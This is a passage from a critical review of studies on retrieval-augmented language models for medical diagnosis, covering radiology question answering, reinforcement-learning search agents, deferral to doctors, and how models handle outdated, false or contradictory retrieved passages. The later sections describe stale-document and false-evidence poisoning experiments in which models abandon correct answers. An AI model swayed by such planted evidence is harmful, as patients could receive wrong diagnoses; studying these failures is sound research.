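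The scoring method could have favoured RaR. Mistral Large marked an answer as correct if the right option appeared in it, and a model given a report on four options may discuss all four before choosing. Wind and colleagues checked 100 marked answers by hand and agreed with every mark, so any such bias was probably small. The single-step prompt invited models to reply that they didn't know, which counted as wrong, whereas the unaided prompt pushed them to guess.

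### How much the reports helped

A radiologist judged the retrieved material relevant for 48 of the 104 questions, or 46%. A single off-topic or incorrect passage was enough to make the material irrelevant, so some of the other 56 reports may have contained useful evidence. For the board questions, which use more standard wording, the share was 74%.

On the 48 questions with relevant material, mean accuracy rose from 68% to 81%. On the other 56, it rose only from about 66% to 70%. The supplement to the preprint *Agentic large language models improve retrieval-based radiology question answering* (Wind, Sopa and colleagues, 2025) gives each model's score on the 48 questions, and subtracting these from the totals gives the scores on the other 56. Of the eight extra questions that the average model got right, nearly six were among the 48, as one would expect if the evidence itself was responsible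 for much of the gain. But Llama 3.3-8B did not improve on the 48, getting 32 right unaided and 30 with the reports.

On about 37% of all 104 questions, the models answered correctly even though the material was irrelevant. That is about 39 correct answers out of the 56 questions with irrelevant material. The same models had answered 37 of those correctly with no report, so the result mostly reflects what they could already answer rather than resistance to bad evidence.

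Wind and colleagues also report "hallucinations" in about 9% of answers, but they count only wrong choices made when the retrieved material was relevant. They don't count wrong answers that followed a poor search, or invented facts that supported a right answer. The 9% is again a share of all 104 questions. Among the 48 where such an error was possible, the rate was about 20%.

The paper's claim that RaR reduced hallucinations is hard to assess, because a model without retrieved material cannot hallucinate under this definition. The nearest comparison is the number of wrong answers to the same 48 questions, which fell from about 15 to 9 for the average model, but this only restates the gain in accuracy.

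One of these errors was common to all 25 models. A 15-year-old boy with scoliosis and frequent nosebleeds had a small nodule in his right lung. The models diagnosed a pulmonary arteriovenous malformation, an abnormal connection between an artery and a vein, which doctors associate with nosebleeds. The correct diagnosis was a pulmonary varix, a widened vein with no such connection. The search had found the fact that distinguishes the two, and the report included it, but the models failed to apply it. The radiologist who took the test made the same mistake unaided and corrected it after reading the report.

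### Supplied options and borrowed ability

RaR's plan depends on a list of candidate diagnoses, and in every test the list included the correct one. Wind and colleagues intend RaR for open questions and used answer options only to make scoring reliable, but without those options a model would first have to write the list itself.

Suppose that a model's own list of four diseases contains the right one for 70% of patients, and that RaR picks it out in 80% of those cases. Overall accuracy would be 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%. Better searches for the listed diseases could not raise it above 70% unless an article happened to mention the missing one. In the oral examinations of Chiu and colleagues, poor hypotheses were the most common cause of failure, ahead of premature closure. Searching for every option addresses only premature closure. A longer list would help with poor hypotheses, but ten candidates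 could need 40 searches.

The smaller models also relied on larger ones to prepare the evidence. Mistral Large extracted the key phrases, GPT-4o-mini planned the searches and wrote the report, and every model received the same text. Wind and colleagues acknowledge that their test measures how well a model uses prepared evidence, not whether it can carry out these steps itself. A hospital that wanted the 66% achieved by Ministral-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, would have to run the larger models too.

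The paper omits several simple controls that would show how much the small models' performance depended on GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini could have answered the questions alone, or written the same kind of report without searching. Ministral-8B could have run the whole workflow itself, or read the Radiopaedia passages without GPT-4o-mini's commentary. If GPT-4o-mini could already answer most of the questions correctly, its choice of evidence could have favoured the correct answers, even with an instruction to stay neutral.

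The closest thing to a control is the radiologist, who answered 51% of the questions correctly unaided and 68% with the same reports. The reports evidently contained information that a trained reader could use. But the gain could have come from Radiopaedia's articles or from the way GPT-4o-mini had selected and arranged them, and the radiologist was also seeing the questions for the second time. Models given identical reports still ranged from 42% to 88% in accuracy, which is one reason to think the reports did not simply state the answers.

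There is also no control for reasoning. The unaided prompt contained no instruction to reason, while the RaR report worked through each option in turn. Prompting the model to list the points for and against each option from memory would have separated the effect of this structure from that of the search. The omission matters because, in the rare-disease comparison by Wang et al., reasoning alone accounted for nearly all of one model's apparent gain from retrieval.

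The unaided baseline is also in some doubt. According to the methods section, unaided models received the options. But the supplement presents 20 unaided GPT-3.5 answers as replies to the question text alone. The first, "a benign breast lesion, such as a lipoma or fibroadenoma", matches none of the four options. If the team scored answers like these, part of GPT-3.5's rise from 57% to 68% came from seeing the options. The printed answers may equally come from a separate run.

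### Guidelines for children's chest X-rays

RaR used reports in place of images, but *Evidence-Guided Diagnostic Reasoning for Pediatric Chest Radiology* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested retrieval with the images included. A specialised model first lists the abnormalities on a child's chest X-ray. The system then searches a library of imaging guidelines once for each child, using these findings as the query. GPT-4o receives the X-ray, the findings with an explanation of each, the child's age and sex, and three passages from the library. It chooses among bronchitis, bronchiolitis, pneumonia, broncho-pneumonia, "other disease" and "no finding".

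The team ran the system with and without retrieved guidelines on 500 X-rays:

| Measure | Without guidelines | With guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 87.0% | 87.9% |
| F1 score | 61.4% | 78.2% |

The F1 score combines the share of the model's diagnoses that are right with the share of true diagnoses that the model finds. Its rise of nearly 17 points is inconsistent with a rise of only 0.9 in accuracy.

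The accuracy figure appears to count six yes-or-no judgements for each child, one for each label. On the full test set, the overall accuracy of 90.1% equals the average of the accuracies for the six labels. A model that mistakes bronchitis for pneumonia gets two judgements wrong but still earns credit for the other four. If each child has one diagnosis, the share of children with a wrong diagnosis is therefore three times the error rate:

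- Without guidelines: 3 × 13.0% = 39.0% wrong, so 61.0% right.
- With guidelines: 3 × 12.1% = 36.3% wrong, so 63.7% right.

When each child has one diagnosis and the F1 score pools all the children, the score should equal accuracy, the share of children diagnosed correctly. The F1 score without guidelines almost exactly matches accuracy, but the score with guidelines is more than 14 points higher, which suggests that Zhao and colleagues calculated it differently. The accuracy figures give a safer estimate of the gain from guidelines, about 3 points, or 13 or 14 of the 500 children.

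Even this may be slightly overstated, because the team compared one to five passages on the same 500 X-rays and three did best. With five, accuracy dropped to 87.1%, almost the level without any guidelines. Extra passages can cancel nearly all the benefit of the first few, even when they come from a small library that specialists have checked. The study did not try a separate search for each of the six labels, so it doesn't show whether RaR's approach would have done better.

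### The time that repeated searches take

The X-ray system took 6 to 9 seconds per child, depending on the model, while RaR takes minutes per question. Averaged over groups of models, the time per question rose from 54 seconds unaided to 324 seconds with RaR, and from 35 to 168 seconds on the board questions.

Preparing the report took about 100 seconds per question, regardless of which model answered. For a small model, this was most of the delay. Ministral-8B's time per question rose from 4 seconds to 125, adding about three and a half hours over 104 questions, and it answered 20 more correctly. The time for Qwen 3-235B, a large reasoning model, rose from 98 seconds to 1,703, or 28 minutes per question. Nearly all of its delay came after the report was ready, presumably because it reasoned at length about the report. It took about 46 hours longer over the whole test and answered one more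 question correctly.

A few minutes may be acceptable for a difficult scan that can wait, but not for a patient in the emergency department. The research modules work independently, so running their searches at the same time could shorten the preparation, though this would not help with a model like Qwen 3-235B. RaR also follows its whole plan even when the model could answer correctly without searching, which wastes time and can lead a strong model to change a correct answer to a wrong one. Wind and colleagues suggest starting the searches only when the model is uncertain.

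## Training a model to decide when to search

RaR runs its whole plan of searches for every question. A developer could instead describe the search tools in the prompt and let the model choose when to use them, but a model that hasn't been trained to make this choice may make little use of the freedom. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Agentic RAG System Training for Traceable Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave a model three search tools and told it there was no fixed order for using them. In 62.8% of common-disease cases and 40.1% of rare-disease cases, it went through the tools in the order the prompt listed them and then gave its diagnosis.

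A prompt can describe the tools, but it doesn't give the model experience of which searches lead to the right diagnosis. Ordinary training on solved cases doesn't either, because a solved case contains the findings and the diagnosis but not the searches that could have connected them.

### Learning from scored attempts

In reinforcement learning, the model works through the same training case several times, with enough randomness that its attempts differ. A program scores each attempt, and training then adjusts the model's parameters so that the actions in the better attempts become more likely. Deep-DxSearch, the system that Zheng and colleagues trained, uses a method that compares each attempt only with the others on the same case:

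advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

If four attempts score 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.28. The first attempt has an advantage of 1.4 and the last has one of −1.4. Training makes everything the model wrote in the first attempt more likely, including any pointless searches. If all four attempts score the same, the scores don't distinguish good searches from bad ones, so the model learns nothing from the case.

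These problems are worst when the score depends only on the final diagnosis. Zheng and colleagues trained one version of their system that way, and its attempts shrank to about three steps. The full version, which was also rewarded for finding useful evidence, averaged more than 5.5 steps.

### Five actions and three collections

Deep-DxSearch works with several base models. The main results come from MedGemma-27B, an open medical model from Google with 27 billion parameters. At each step the model chooses one of five actions:

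| Action | What the model writes | What it receives | Limit per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason | Its reading of the evidence so far | Nothing | Required between other actions |
| Look up | Up to ten diseases | The typical findings of each | Once |
| Match | A list of findings | Similar past patients with their diagnoses | Three times |
| Search | Up to three queries to one source | A summary of the documents found | Twice |
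| Diagnose | Up to five diagnoses | Nothing, as the case ends | Once |

The look-up action uses profiles of 16,371 diseases, which list typical findings, although Zheng and colleagues call them guidelines. The profiles of rare diseases come from Orphanet, an expert database, while DeepSeek-V3 compiled the profiles of common diseases from health websites. The search action covers 23.9 million PubMed abstracts, 3.3 million Wikipedia entries and 18 textbooks. A much larger model, with 235 billion parameters, condenses the documents first, so some of Deep-DxSearch's ability comes from a bigger model, as is also true of RaR.

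The match action searches about 155,000 past patients from hospital discharge summaries, published case reports and online consultations. It compares a new patient with an old one finding by finding:

similarity = (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ) / n

Here n is the number of findings in the query, and each m is the highest cosine between one of those findings and any finding in the old record. If three findings have best matches of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.2, the similarity is 0.7. Every finding counts equally, so a chest infection that fills most of a long note cannot dominate the search. However, findings that appear only in the old record do not lower the similarity, which favours long records.

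Unlike a reason-first search, matching can easily bring up a disease the model has not considered, because the query contains findings instead of a suspected disease.

### The reward

The score for an attempt, limited to the range from 0 to 1, is

R = F × V × (w₁M + w₂S + w₃D)

- F is 1 if the attempt follows all the formatting rules and 0 if it breaks any.
- V is normally 1 but falls when too many training attempts use the same sequence of actions.
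- M, for matching, is 0.5 if a retrieved patient has the correct diagnosis, minus 0.1 for each match up to a maximum of 0.3. It is zero if the model repeats a match without changing at least two findings.
- S, for searching, is the cube root of the share of words that the disease names found by the search have in common with the correct diagnosis.
- D, for the diagnosis, is 0.2 + 0.6 × s + M, where s measures how closely the wording of the answer agrees with the correct diagnosis.

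Training has four stages. The first three give a weight of 0.9 to searching, matching and diagnosis in turn, and the last gives 0.3 each to searching and matching and 0.4 to diagnosis. The next table applies the final weights to three invented attempts, with F and V equal to 1. In the first two attempts, the model matches twice and finds a patient with the right disease, and its search gets half the words right.

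| Attempt | M | S | D | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good searches, right diagnosis | 0.3 | 0.79 | 1.1 | 0.77 |
| Good searches, wrong diagnosis | 0.3 | 0.79 | 0.5 | 0.53 |
| No searches, right diagnosis | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.32 |

A wrong diagnosis after good searches scores higher than a right diagnosis from memory. The reward therefore trains the model to search well but does little to discourage unnecessary searches. A single match raises the expected score whenever it has more than a 20% chance of finding a patient with the right disease. After training, the 20 most similar patients included one with the right disease in 60.4% of cases, up from 25.8%.

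Word overlap is also a crude measure of search quality. For example, "viral meningitis" shares half its words with "bacterial meningitis", which needs urgent antibiotics.

### A case of lupus

One logged case concerns a 58-year-old man with six months of worsening muscle weakness, double vision, a drooping eyelid, and numb hands and feet. He had protein in his urine and raised protein in his spinal fluid. A muscle biopsy showed inflammation and a few "ragged red" fibres, which suggest a disease of the mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy. His confirmed diagnosis was systemic lupus erythematosus, in which the immune system attacks many organs. The system took these steps, with reasoning between most of them:

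1. It looked up inflammatory muscle disease, autoimmune disease and mitochondrial muscle disease, and noted that the ragged red fibres made the last of these attractive.
2. It matched his findings against past patients. The results included Guillain-Barré syndrome and other nerve diseases, as well as polymyositis, an inflammatory muscle disease. None of them explained everything.
3. It matched again, dropping the eyelid and adding the protein in his urine and the muscle inflammation. One of the new results was a lupus patient with both.
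4. It looked up lupus and dermatomyositis, which causes muscle weakness and a rash. The profile gave muscle inflammation as a feature of 5% to 10% of lupus cases.
5. It searched PubMed for links between a drooping eyelid and these diseases.
6. It diagnosed dermatomyositis first, lupus second and mitochondrial muscle disease third.

The second match brought up a disease the model had not named before. The answer still counts as wrong by top-1 accuracy, and the printed description of the man includes no rash to support dermatomyositis.

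The log also shows the system breaking two of its own rules. It makes two look-ups, although the prompt allows one, and the second match lists a disease name among the findings. In training, either mistake would have reduced the whole score to zero.

### Results on familiar and unfamiliar sources

Zheng and colleagues assembled 24,142 cases from seven sources. They split the cases from five sources between training and testing, and used the other two sources only for testing.

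On common diseases from the five familiar sources, GPT-4o had a top-1 accuracy of 18.8%, which rose to 24.0% when it could search the same corpus. DeepSeek-R1 reached 23.0% and Deep-DxSearch 42.2%. On rare diseases, the figures were 29.4% for GPT-4o, 34.0% for DeepSeek-R1 and 52.5% for Deep-DxSearch.

Deep-DxSearch's lead was much smaller on the two unfamiliar sources. On Mendeley, a structured table of diseases and symptoms, it scored 52.7%, 5.8 points ahead of the next system. On Xinhua-Rare, a set of 798 rare-disease cases from a Shanghai hospital, it scored 46.3%, against 45.1% for MAC, an untrained system in which several copies of a model act as doctors in a consultation. That last difference is about ten patients, which chance could easily produce.

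### How much the shared data explains

A model trained on cases from a hospital or a website can learn which diseases are common there and which names the answer key uses for them. Ordinary fine-tuning, which doesn't reward searching, gives a rough idea of how much this can raise accuracy. When Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned MedGemma on the training cases and the patient records, its accuracy on rare diseases from one familiar hospital rose from 16.4% to 42.3%. But such learning may not transfer. Fine-tuning lowered the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on Xinhua-Rare from 17.5% to 9.6%.

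Two other base models show how the gains from search and from reinforcement learning can differ between sources:

| Base model and test | No search | Search without training | Search with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, online consultations (familiar) | 9.0% | 19.6% | 49.3% |
| Baichuan-M2, Xinhua-Rare (unfamiliar) | 27.6% | 35.8% | 39.3% |

Access to the tools added 8 to 11 points in both rows. Training then added 30 points on the familiar source and 3.5 on the unfamiliar one. The base models also differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests a hospital should expect gains closer to those in the second row.

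The past patients come from the same five sources as the test cases, which helps a system that has learned to rely on matching. Zheng and colleagues tested the effect of near-duplicates by removing the records most similar to each test case. On RareBench, a rare-disease test set, removing 1.2% of the records lowered accuracy from 71.4% to 64.3%. Accuracy fell by less than 2 points on the other five test sets, so near-duplicates cannot explain most of the system's lead.

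Even Xinhua-Rare was partly familiar, because the system could search about 5,000 other records from the same hospital during the test. The test reasonably models a hospital that lets the system search its own archive, but it doesn't show how the system would do in a hospital without such an archive.

Strict scoring probably also widened the gap. An answer of "fatty liver" could count as wrong if the answer key listed "hepatic steatosis", unless the disease catalogue linked the two names. Training and the matched records both exposed Deep-DxSearch to the catalogue's names, whereas GPT-4o was not given them. The unaided prompt also told models to list diseases without explanation, so GPT-4o could not reason in writing first.

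### Which rewards and sources mattered

Zheng and colleagues removed parts of the system one after another and measured the loss of accuracy. Dropping the reward for varied sequences lowered accuracy by about 4 points. Dropping the rewards for finding evidence lowered it by a further 6.6 points on common diseases and 10.9 on rare ones, more than dropping any other reward did.

| Source removed | Loss on common diseases | Loss on rare diseases | Time saved per case |
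|---|---|---|---|
| Literature | 3.2 points | 1.1 points | 12.6 seconds |
| Disease profiles | 1.6 points | 3.1 points | 2.9 seconds |
| Past patients | 5.5 points | 4.1 points | 6.2 seconds |

Past patients' cases contributed most in both groups. Searching the literature took twice as long as matching and added less, especially for rare diseases, where one might expect a model's memory to need the most help. The size of each effect is uncertain because it depends on the order in which components were removed, and a second table in the paper gives different losses for rare diseases, though past patients' cases also have the largest effect in that table.

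These results raise doubts about the system as a source of evidence. A past case with the same diagnosis can help identify the right disease, but it gives a doctor weaker grounds for accepting that diagnosis than a guideline would.

### Three doctors and 150 cases

Zheng and colleagues asked three doctors, whose experience ranged from six to more than ten years, to diagnose 150 cases unaided, with DeepSeek-R1, and with Deep-DxSearch. Fifty common-disease cases and 50 rare-disease cases came from the familiar sources, and the other 50 came from Xinhua-Rare.

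| Cases | Unaided | With DeepSeek-R1 | With Deep-DxSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 | 45.6% | 60.9% | 69.1% |
| Xinhua-Rare (50) | 44.0% | 58.7% | 67.3% |

Doctors scored 23 points higher with Deep-DxSearch than when working alone, and 15 points higher with an ordinary reasoning model that had no access to the corpus. The 8-point difference amounts to about 12 cases per doctor. Deep-DxSearch's advantage was just as large on Xinhua-Rare, which is encouraging given its narrow lead over MAC there.

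With only three doctors, the result depends heavily on how each of them uses advice. The doctors also seem to have diagnosed the same cases under each condition, and although Zheng and colleagues randomised the order of assistance, a doctor may still remember a striking case. The comparison also omits each system's accuracy on the 150 cases when used alone, so readers cannot tell whether the doctors corrected the system's mistakes or mostly adopted its answers.

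On five-point scales, the doctors rated Deep-DxSearch above DeepSeek-R1 for transparency (4.2 against 3.3) and clinical usefulness (4.5 against 3.2), but far below it for speed (2.0 against 4.0). Zheng and colleagues attribute the low speed score to the time needed to review the evidence. But on their scale, any system that takes more than 30 seconds to respond gets a low mark, and Deep-DxSearch averages 32 seconds.

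In a separate review of 110 cases, three doctors judged nearly all the reasoning and look-up steps sound, but considered only 66.7% of the complete case logs free of hallucinations. Most errors in the remaining logs were minor.

### Why 216 diagnoses failed

Three other doctors examined 216 cases in which the right diagnosis was missing from the system's top five. Half the cases involved common diseases and half rare ones, and a case could have more than one cause of failure. The table gives the average number of cases per doctor for four of the twelve causes.

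| Cause | Common diseases (108) | Rare diseases (108) |
|---|---|---|
| Debatable answer key | 40 | 15.3 |
| Key findings missed in the search | 20 | 15 |
| Premature closure | 24 | 31 |
| Competing diagnoses not distinguished | 12 | 18.7 |

The doctors doubted the answer key in more than a third of the common-disease failures. The system's real accuracy on common diseases may therefore be higher than the measured 42.2%, and GPT-4o's may also be higher than measured. Training on a debatable key also teaches a model to reproduce the doubtful labels, which raises its score without improving its diagnoses.

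The system failed more often on rare diseases because it settled on a diagnosis too early or could not separate similar conditions. The lupus log shows the second problem, where the system found the right disease but ranked another above it. The system still often settled too early, even though the reward encouraged long searches.

### Rewarding both the query and the summary

Shared words can miss useful evidence, because a document may describe a disease exactly without using the name in the answer key. Miao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *C-MIG*, tried another way to score the steps. C-MIG's model thinks, searches, receives three documents and refines them into a short summary, for up to three rounds. A second model, whose parameters never change, then measures whether the evidence has made the correct diagnosis more probable:

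gain = log P(correct diagnosis, given the new evidence) − log P(correct diagnosis, given the earlier evidence)

Averaging P over the tokens of the diagnosis keeps long names from being at a disadvantage. If the evidence raises P from 0.1 to 0.4, the gain is log 4, or about 1.39. The second model doesn't need the diagnosis in advance, because the program supplies it from the answer key.

C-MIG's reward for queries compares the gain from each search with the gain from the one before. The reward is zero if the first search did not help, which stops the model from searching badly at first to make the next search look better. It is also zero if the model searches only once, or if the second search helps, but less than the first did. This encourages the model to keep improving its queries, but like Deep-DxSearch, C-MIG doesn't reward stopping early.

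The refinement reward measures the gain from the summary compared with the question alone, and only the better half of the summaries that helped receive it. With an existing method, a 3-billion-parameter model had an average score of 20.6. Adding the query reward alone raised the score to 23.6, adding the refinement reward alone raised it to 23.1, and adding both raised it to 24.7.

The next table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter model. Search-R1 is an earlier method that rewards only the final answer. Scores run from 0 to 100. Each is the average of two measures, one for whether the model's diagnosis exactly matches the name in the answer key and one for how close the two diagnoses are in the International Classification of Diseases.

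| Test | Search-R1 | C-MIG | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated cases, as in training | 57.1 | 63.0 | 32.5 | 31.5 |
| MedQA without options | 15.9 | 15.7 | 24.6 | 18.6 |
| MedXpertQA without options | 4.9 | 10.5 | 23.8 | 10.7 |
| Urology consultations | 15.5 | 19.4 | 17.0 | 20.2 |
| Average of the four | 23.3 | 27.1 | 24.5 | 20.3 |

C-MIG's small model beats both large ones on average, but only because of the simulated cases. These cover 48 diseases, whose names the model learned in training. On the other three tests, C-MIG averages 15.2, compared with 21.8 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 16.5 for GPT-5.2. Even on the simulated cases, most of the improvement came from rewarding the final answer. The untrained model scored 4.4, Search-R1, which rewards the final answer, raised that to 57.1, and C-MIG added another 5.9 points.

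On MedQA, GPT-5.2 matched the exact name of the diagnosis in only 12% of cases, whereas GPT-4, a much older model, got 76% of such questions right in the test by Savage and colleagues. The gap is hard to explain unless the marking rejected many acceptable diagnoses that GPT-5.2 gave under other names.

The more useful finding for developers may be that the scoring model needs little medical knowledge. When Miao and colleagues replaced the 3-billion-parameter scorer with one ten times its size, the average rose by only 0.5 points. The scorer's stability mattered much more than its expertise, since the average fell to 21.3 when the model in training scored its own evidence.

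### Deferring to a human

Deep-DxSearch and C-MIG always end with a diagnosis, however weak the evidence. *TrustMed-RL* (Zhan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) trains an 8-billion-parameter model that can hand the case to a human instead. The model interviews a simulated patient, chooses from 21 physical examinations and 42 tests, consults specialists about the results, and may search the literature up to three times. It can defer when an image shows the wrong body part or the wrong kind of scan, or when the evidence is trustworthy but insufficient for a safe diagnosis.

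For cases with images, the reward for a diagnosis is

R = d × (0.10 + 0.90 × √c)

Here d is the credit for a correct answer, and c is the share of the available image records for which the model has obtained a specialist's report. A correct diagnosis earns 0.10 with no reports, 0.55 with a quarter of them, and 1 with all of them. Deep-DxSearch's reward, by contrast, gives credit for good searches even when the diagnosis is wrong.

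The model searched the literature in 18.1% of cases before training, 53.2% after imitating consultations by larger models, and 93.0% after reinforcement learning. Accuracy on 2,500 test cases rose from 16.3% to 24.7% and then to 37.1%, close to GPT-4o's 37.9% but well below GPT-5's 54.2%. The search tool excludes the article each case came from, a precaution that Zheng and colleagues do not describe for their literature search. The model also learned to order more tests and obtain more reports, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from searching.

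Zhan and colleagues labelled a case "out of knowledge" if their test models had failed it on every attempt, with and without retrieval. Deferring on such a case earns a reward of up to 0.45, while deferring on any other case incurs a penalty of 0.05. There is no penalty for a wrong diagnosis after at least one test or examination. A model that is unsure which kind of case it has may therefore earn more reward by guessing, although in a hospital a wrong diagnosis is usually worse than an unnecessary referral.

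Reinforcement learning also weakened the other kind of deferral. The model caught 82.2% of images of the wrong type, down from 92.2%, and 52.6% of images showing the wrong body part, down from 73.3%. False alarms also fell, from 3.9% to 2.2%, so the model had become more likely to accept images in general.

The main accuracy test counts every deferral to a doctor as a failure. On test cases that the earlier models had never solved, the trained model was right about 10% of the time, so handing most of those patients to a doctor would have been safer.

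## When retrieved text contradicts the model's diagnosis

Even a model that searches well must handle passages that contradict its diagnosis. The passage and the diagnosis can each be right or wrong, which gives four possibilities. The table illustrates them with the hiker who has spotted fever.

| First diagnosis | Passage | Example | What a good system does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right, but doesn't apply | Antibody tests detect spotted fever reliably, which is true weeks into the illness but not on day four | Keeps the diagnosis and explains the mismatch |
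| Right | Wrong | An old web page says the disease occurs only in the Rocky Mountains | Keeps the diagnosis and flags the page |
| Wrong (Lyme disease) | Right | A guideline links low platelets and a rash on the wrists to spotted fever | Changes the diagnosis |
| Wrong (Lyme disease) | Wrong | A past patient's record labels the same findings as measles | Searches again or refers the case to a doctor |

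*CLEAR* (2026) describes a system that could help in the last situation. It searches again on the disputed point only when the evidence so far justifies neither keeping nor changing the conclusion.

A fixed rule cannot handle all four situations. Suppose that a passage contradicts the model's diagnosis in 100 cases, with these invented counts:

| Diagnosis and passage | Cases | Right if the system always follows the passage | Right if it never does |
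|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis right, passage doesn't apply | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Diagnosis right, passage wrong | 35 | 0 | 35 |
| Diagnosis wrong, passage right | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 40 | 45 |

A system that always chose correctly between the two would get 85 cases right and could refer the other 15. Choosing correctly in 46 of those 85 cases would be enough to beat both rules.

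### Outdated advice

In experiments, models tend to follow the retrieved passage. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 87 medical questions on which official advice had changed. They noted which questions each model answered correctly without retrieval, then asked again with one line of outdated advice in the prompt.

Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 30% of its correct answers, and the similar-sized Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 37%, when the prompt did not tell them to trust the document. When the prompt told them to follow the document if it conflicted with their prior knowledge, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. Larger models did no better, with Llama-3.1-70B abandoning 58 of 64 correct answers under the same instruction. In a separate stress test, GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of 83.

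The higher figures partly measure how well models follow such an instruction. The 30% and 37% figures are better estimates of what models do without one, but Ahmed and colleagues report them only for the two small models.

Current advice in the same format corrected 97% to 100% of the wrong answers from the Llama and Qwen models. The amount of outdated material that a system can tolerate therefore depends on how many wrong answers the model has to correct. Llama-3.1-8B started with 56 right answers and 31 wrong ones, and outdated advice cost it 37 of the right ones. If s is the share of outdated passages and current advice corrects every wrong answer, retrieval breaks even when

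31 × (1 − s) = 37 × s

which gives an s of about 46%. GPT-5.5 had only 4 wrong answers to correct and lost 74 right ones, so its break-even point is about 5%. On these questions, a library with one outdated document in ten would help the small model and harm GPT-5.5. The questions are an extreme test, however, because the team chose them for their changed answers, and a full guideline would give more context than one line.

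Adding dates helped little. Ahmed and colleagues tested 50 changes in advice, some of them medical. They kept the old evidence the same and moved the date of the question from before each change to after it. Qwen2.5-72B switched to the new answer in 6 cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 7. When the prompt stated when the old advice had stopped applying, these models switched in 47 to 50 cases. Smaller models improved much less.

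The team also tried a reranker that ranks recent documents higher. With correct dates, it reduced the share of abandoned answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points. With wrong dates, it never selected the current document. A hospital would do better to record when each piece of advice expired, but someone has to keep those records up to date.

### False and contradictory pages

*HealthContradict* (2025) pairs each of 920 yes-or-no health questions, such as whether coffee helps people lose weight, with two web pages that give opposite answers. Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026) used it in *When Evidence Conflicts* to test six open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters.

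| Pages in the prompt | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 82.4% |
| Correct page | 91.6% |
| False page | 42.5% |
| Correct page, then false page | 82.5% |
| False page, then correct page | 71.4% |

On average, the false page must have turned at least 48% of the models' right answers into wrong ones, and more if it also corrected some wrong answers. With both pages in the prompt, swapping their order changed 11.4% to 25.2% of answers, depending on the model. A reranker that puts the wrong passage first can therefore change the answer even when the search has also found the right passage.

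After the models read only the false page, their confidence was about as likely to be higher for a wrong answer as for a right one. Han and colleagues trained a detector to predict confident mistakes and combined its output with the model's confidence. When the system answered only the quarter of questions it rated safest, the combined score raised accuracy by 33.4 points over confidence alone. But they had trained this detector on other examples in which the model read only a false page. A detector trained across conditions did no better than chance on such examples, and a hospital can't know in advance which kind of page its system has found.

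Han and colleagues allowed only a yes or no, so the models could not reason in writing. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) did let models reason. They replaced the treatment in reports of real clinical trials with something else, in some cases a household object or a poison. Nine models mostly accepted the altered evidence. Even with a prompt that encouraged scepticism, the replacement raised the share of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points in every model. Step-by-step reasoning made no meaningful difference. Some models noticed in their reasoning that the treatment was implausible and then explained the problem away.

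These questions were about treatments and asked what the studies showed, so a model could reasonably take the evidence as given. But a diagnostic prompt that tells the model to answer from the sources gives it a similar reason to accept them. Li, Zhan and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Benchmarking retrieval-augmented large language models in biomedical NLP*, that retrieval helped on most biomedical language tasks but models struggled when the retrieved knowledge was false.

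Contradictions among real research papers may do less damage. In *Contradictions in Context*, Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025) had five models answer questions about medicines from PubMed abstracts published between 1975 and 2025. They report that using the most contradictory abstracts instead of the most relevant ones reduced the answers' word overlap with official leaflets by 18.2% on average, but their results table shows a fall of only about 12%. Replacing the most relevant abstracts with the least contradictory ones also reduced the overlap, by about 9%, so most of the loss seems to come from using less relevant abstracts. Word overlap is also a poor measure of whether medical advice is correct.

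### A correct classifier overruled

Retrieval can also displace a correct diagnosis that came from another program. Feto, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026), in *Enhancing Clinical Decision Support and Differential Diagnosis with Knowledge Graphs*, built a system that diagnoses 103 diseases from blood counts. Its graphs are networks of correlations between blood measurements, one for each disease. The system works in five steps:

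1. **Simulate.** Equations based on each disease's network generate curves that show how ten blood measurements might change over time.
2. **Classify.** A neural network trained on such curves names the three most likely diseases for a new curve.
3. **Describe.** A program reduces the curve to words for whether each measurement rose or fell.
4. **Search.** The system compares this description with 19 patterns from British clinical guidance and retrieves the closest three.
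5. **Write.** GPT-4o-mini receives the classifier's three diseases and the three patterns, and writes a diagnosis with alternatives, evidence and caveats.

In 96 usable outputs, the classifier's first choice was right 88 times (91.7%), but GPT-4o-mini's text mentioned the true diagnosis only 69 times (71.9%). So at least 19 times, GPT-4o-mini had the classifier's correct diagnosis in its prompt and left it out. Feto and colleagues attribute this mainly to the retrieved patterns.

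GPT-4o-mini's first choice differed from the classifier's in 24 cases. If both counts used the same rule for matching disease names, at least 19 of the 24 changes replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong one, and at most 2 corrected a mistake.

The paper's example is a case of polymyalgia rheumatica, an inflammatory disease that causes pain and stiffness in the shoulders and hips. The classifier correctly identified it from the curve. The search used only the words for rising and falling measurements, and the patterns it returned supported another disease, which GPT-4o-mini then ranked above polymyalgia rheumatica. The blood values and the rival diagnosis appear only in a supplement.

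A blood count is weak evidence for polymyalgia rheumatica. Doctors rely on the symptoms and on two inflammation tests that are not part of the count, so the count could easily fit the pattern of another disease just as well.

The design made such errors likely. Each of the 19 patterns covered one disease, so at least 84 of the 103 diseases had no pattern, yet the search always returned three patterns. The prompt also restricted GPT-4o-mini to citing retrieved patterns, so it often had evidence only for a wrong disease.

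The citations did not reveal the problem. GPT-4o-mini cited the patterns in 94 of the 96 outputs. Another model, GPT-4o, scored how well the evidence supported each output on a five-point scale, and its scores averaged 3.60 when the classifier was right and 3.63 when it was wrong.

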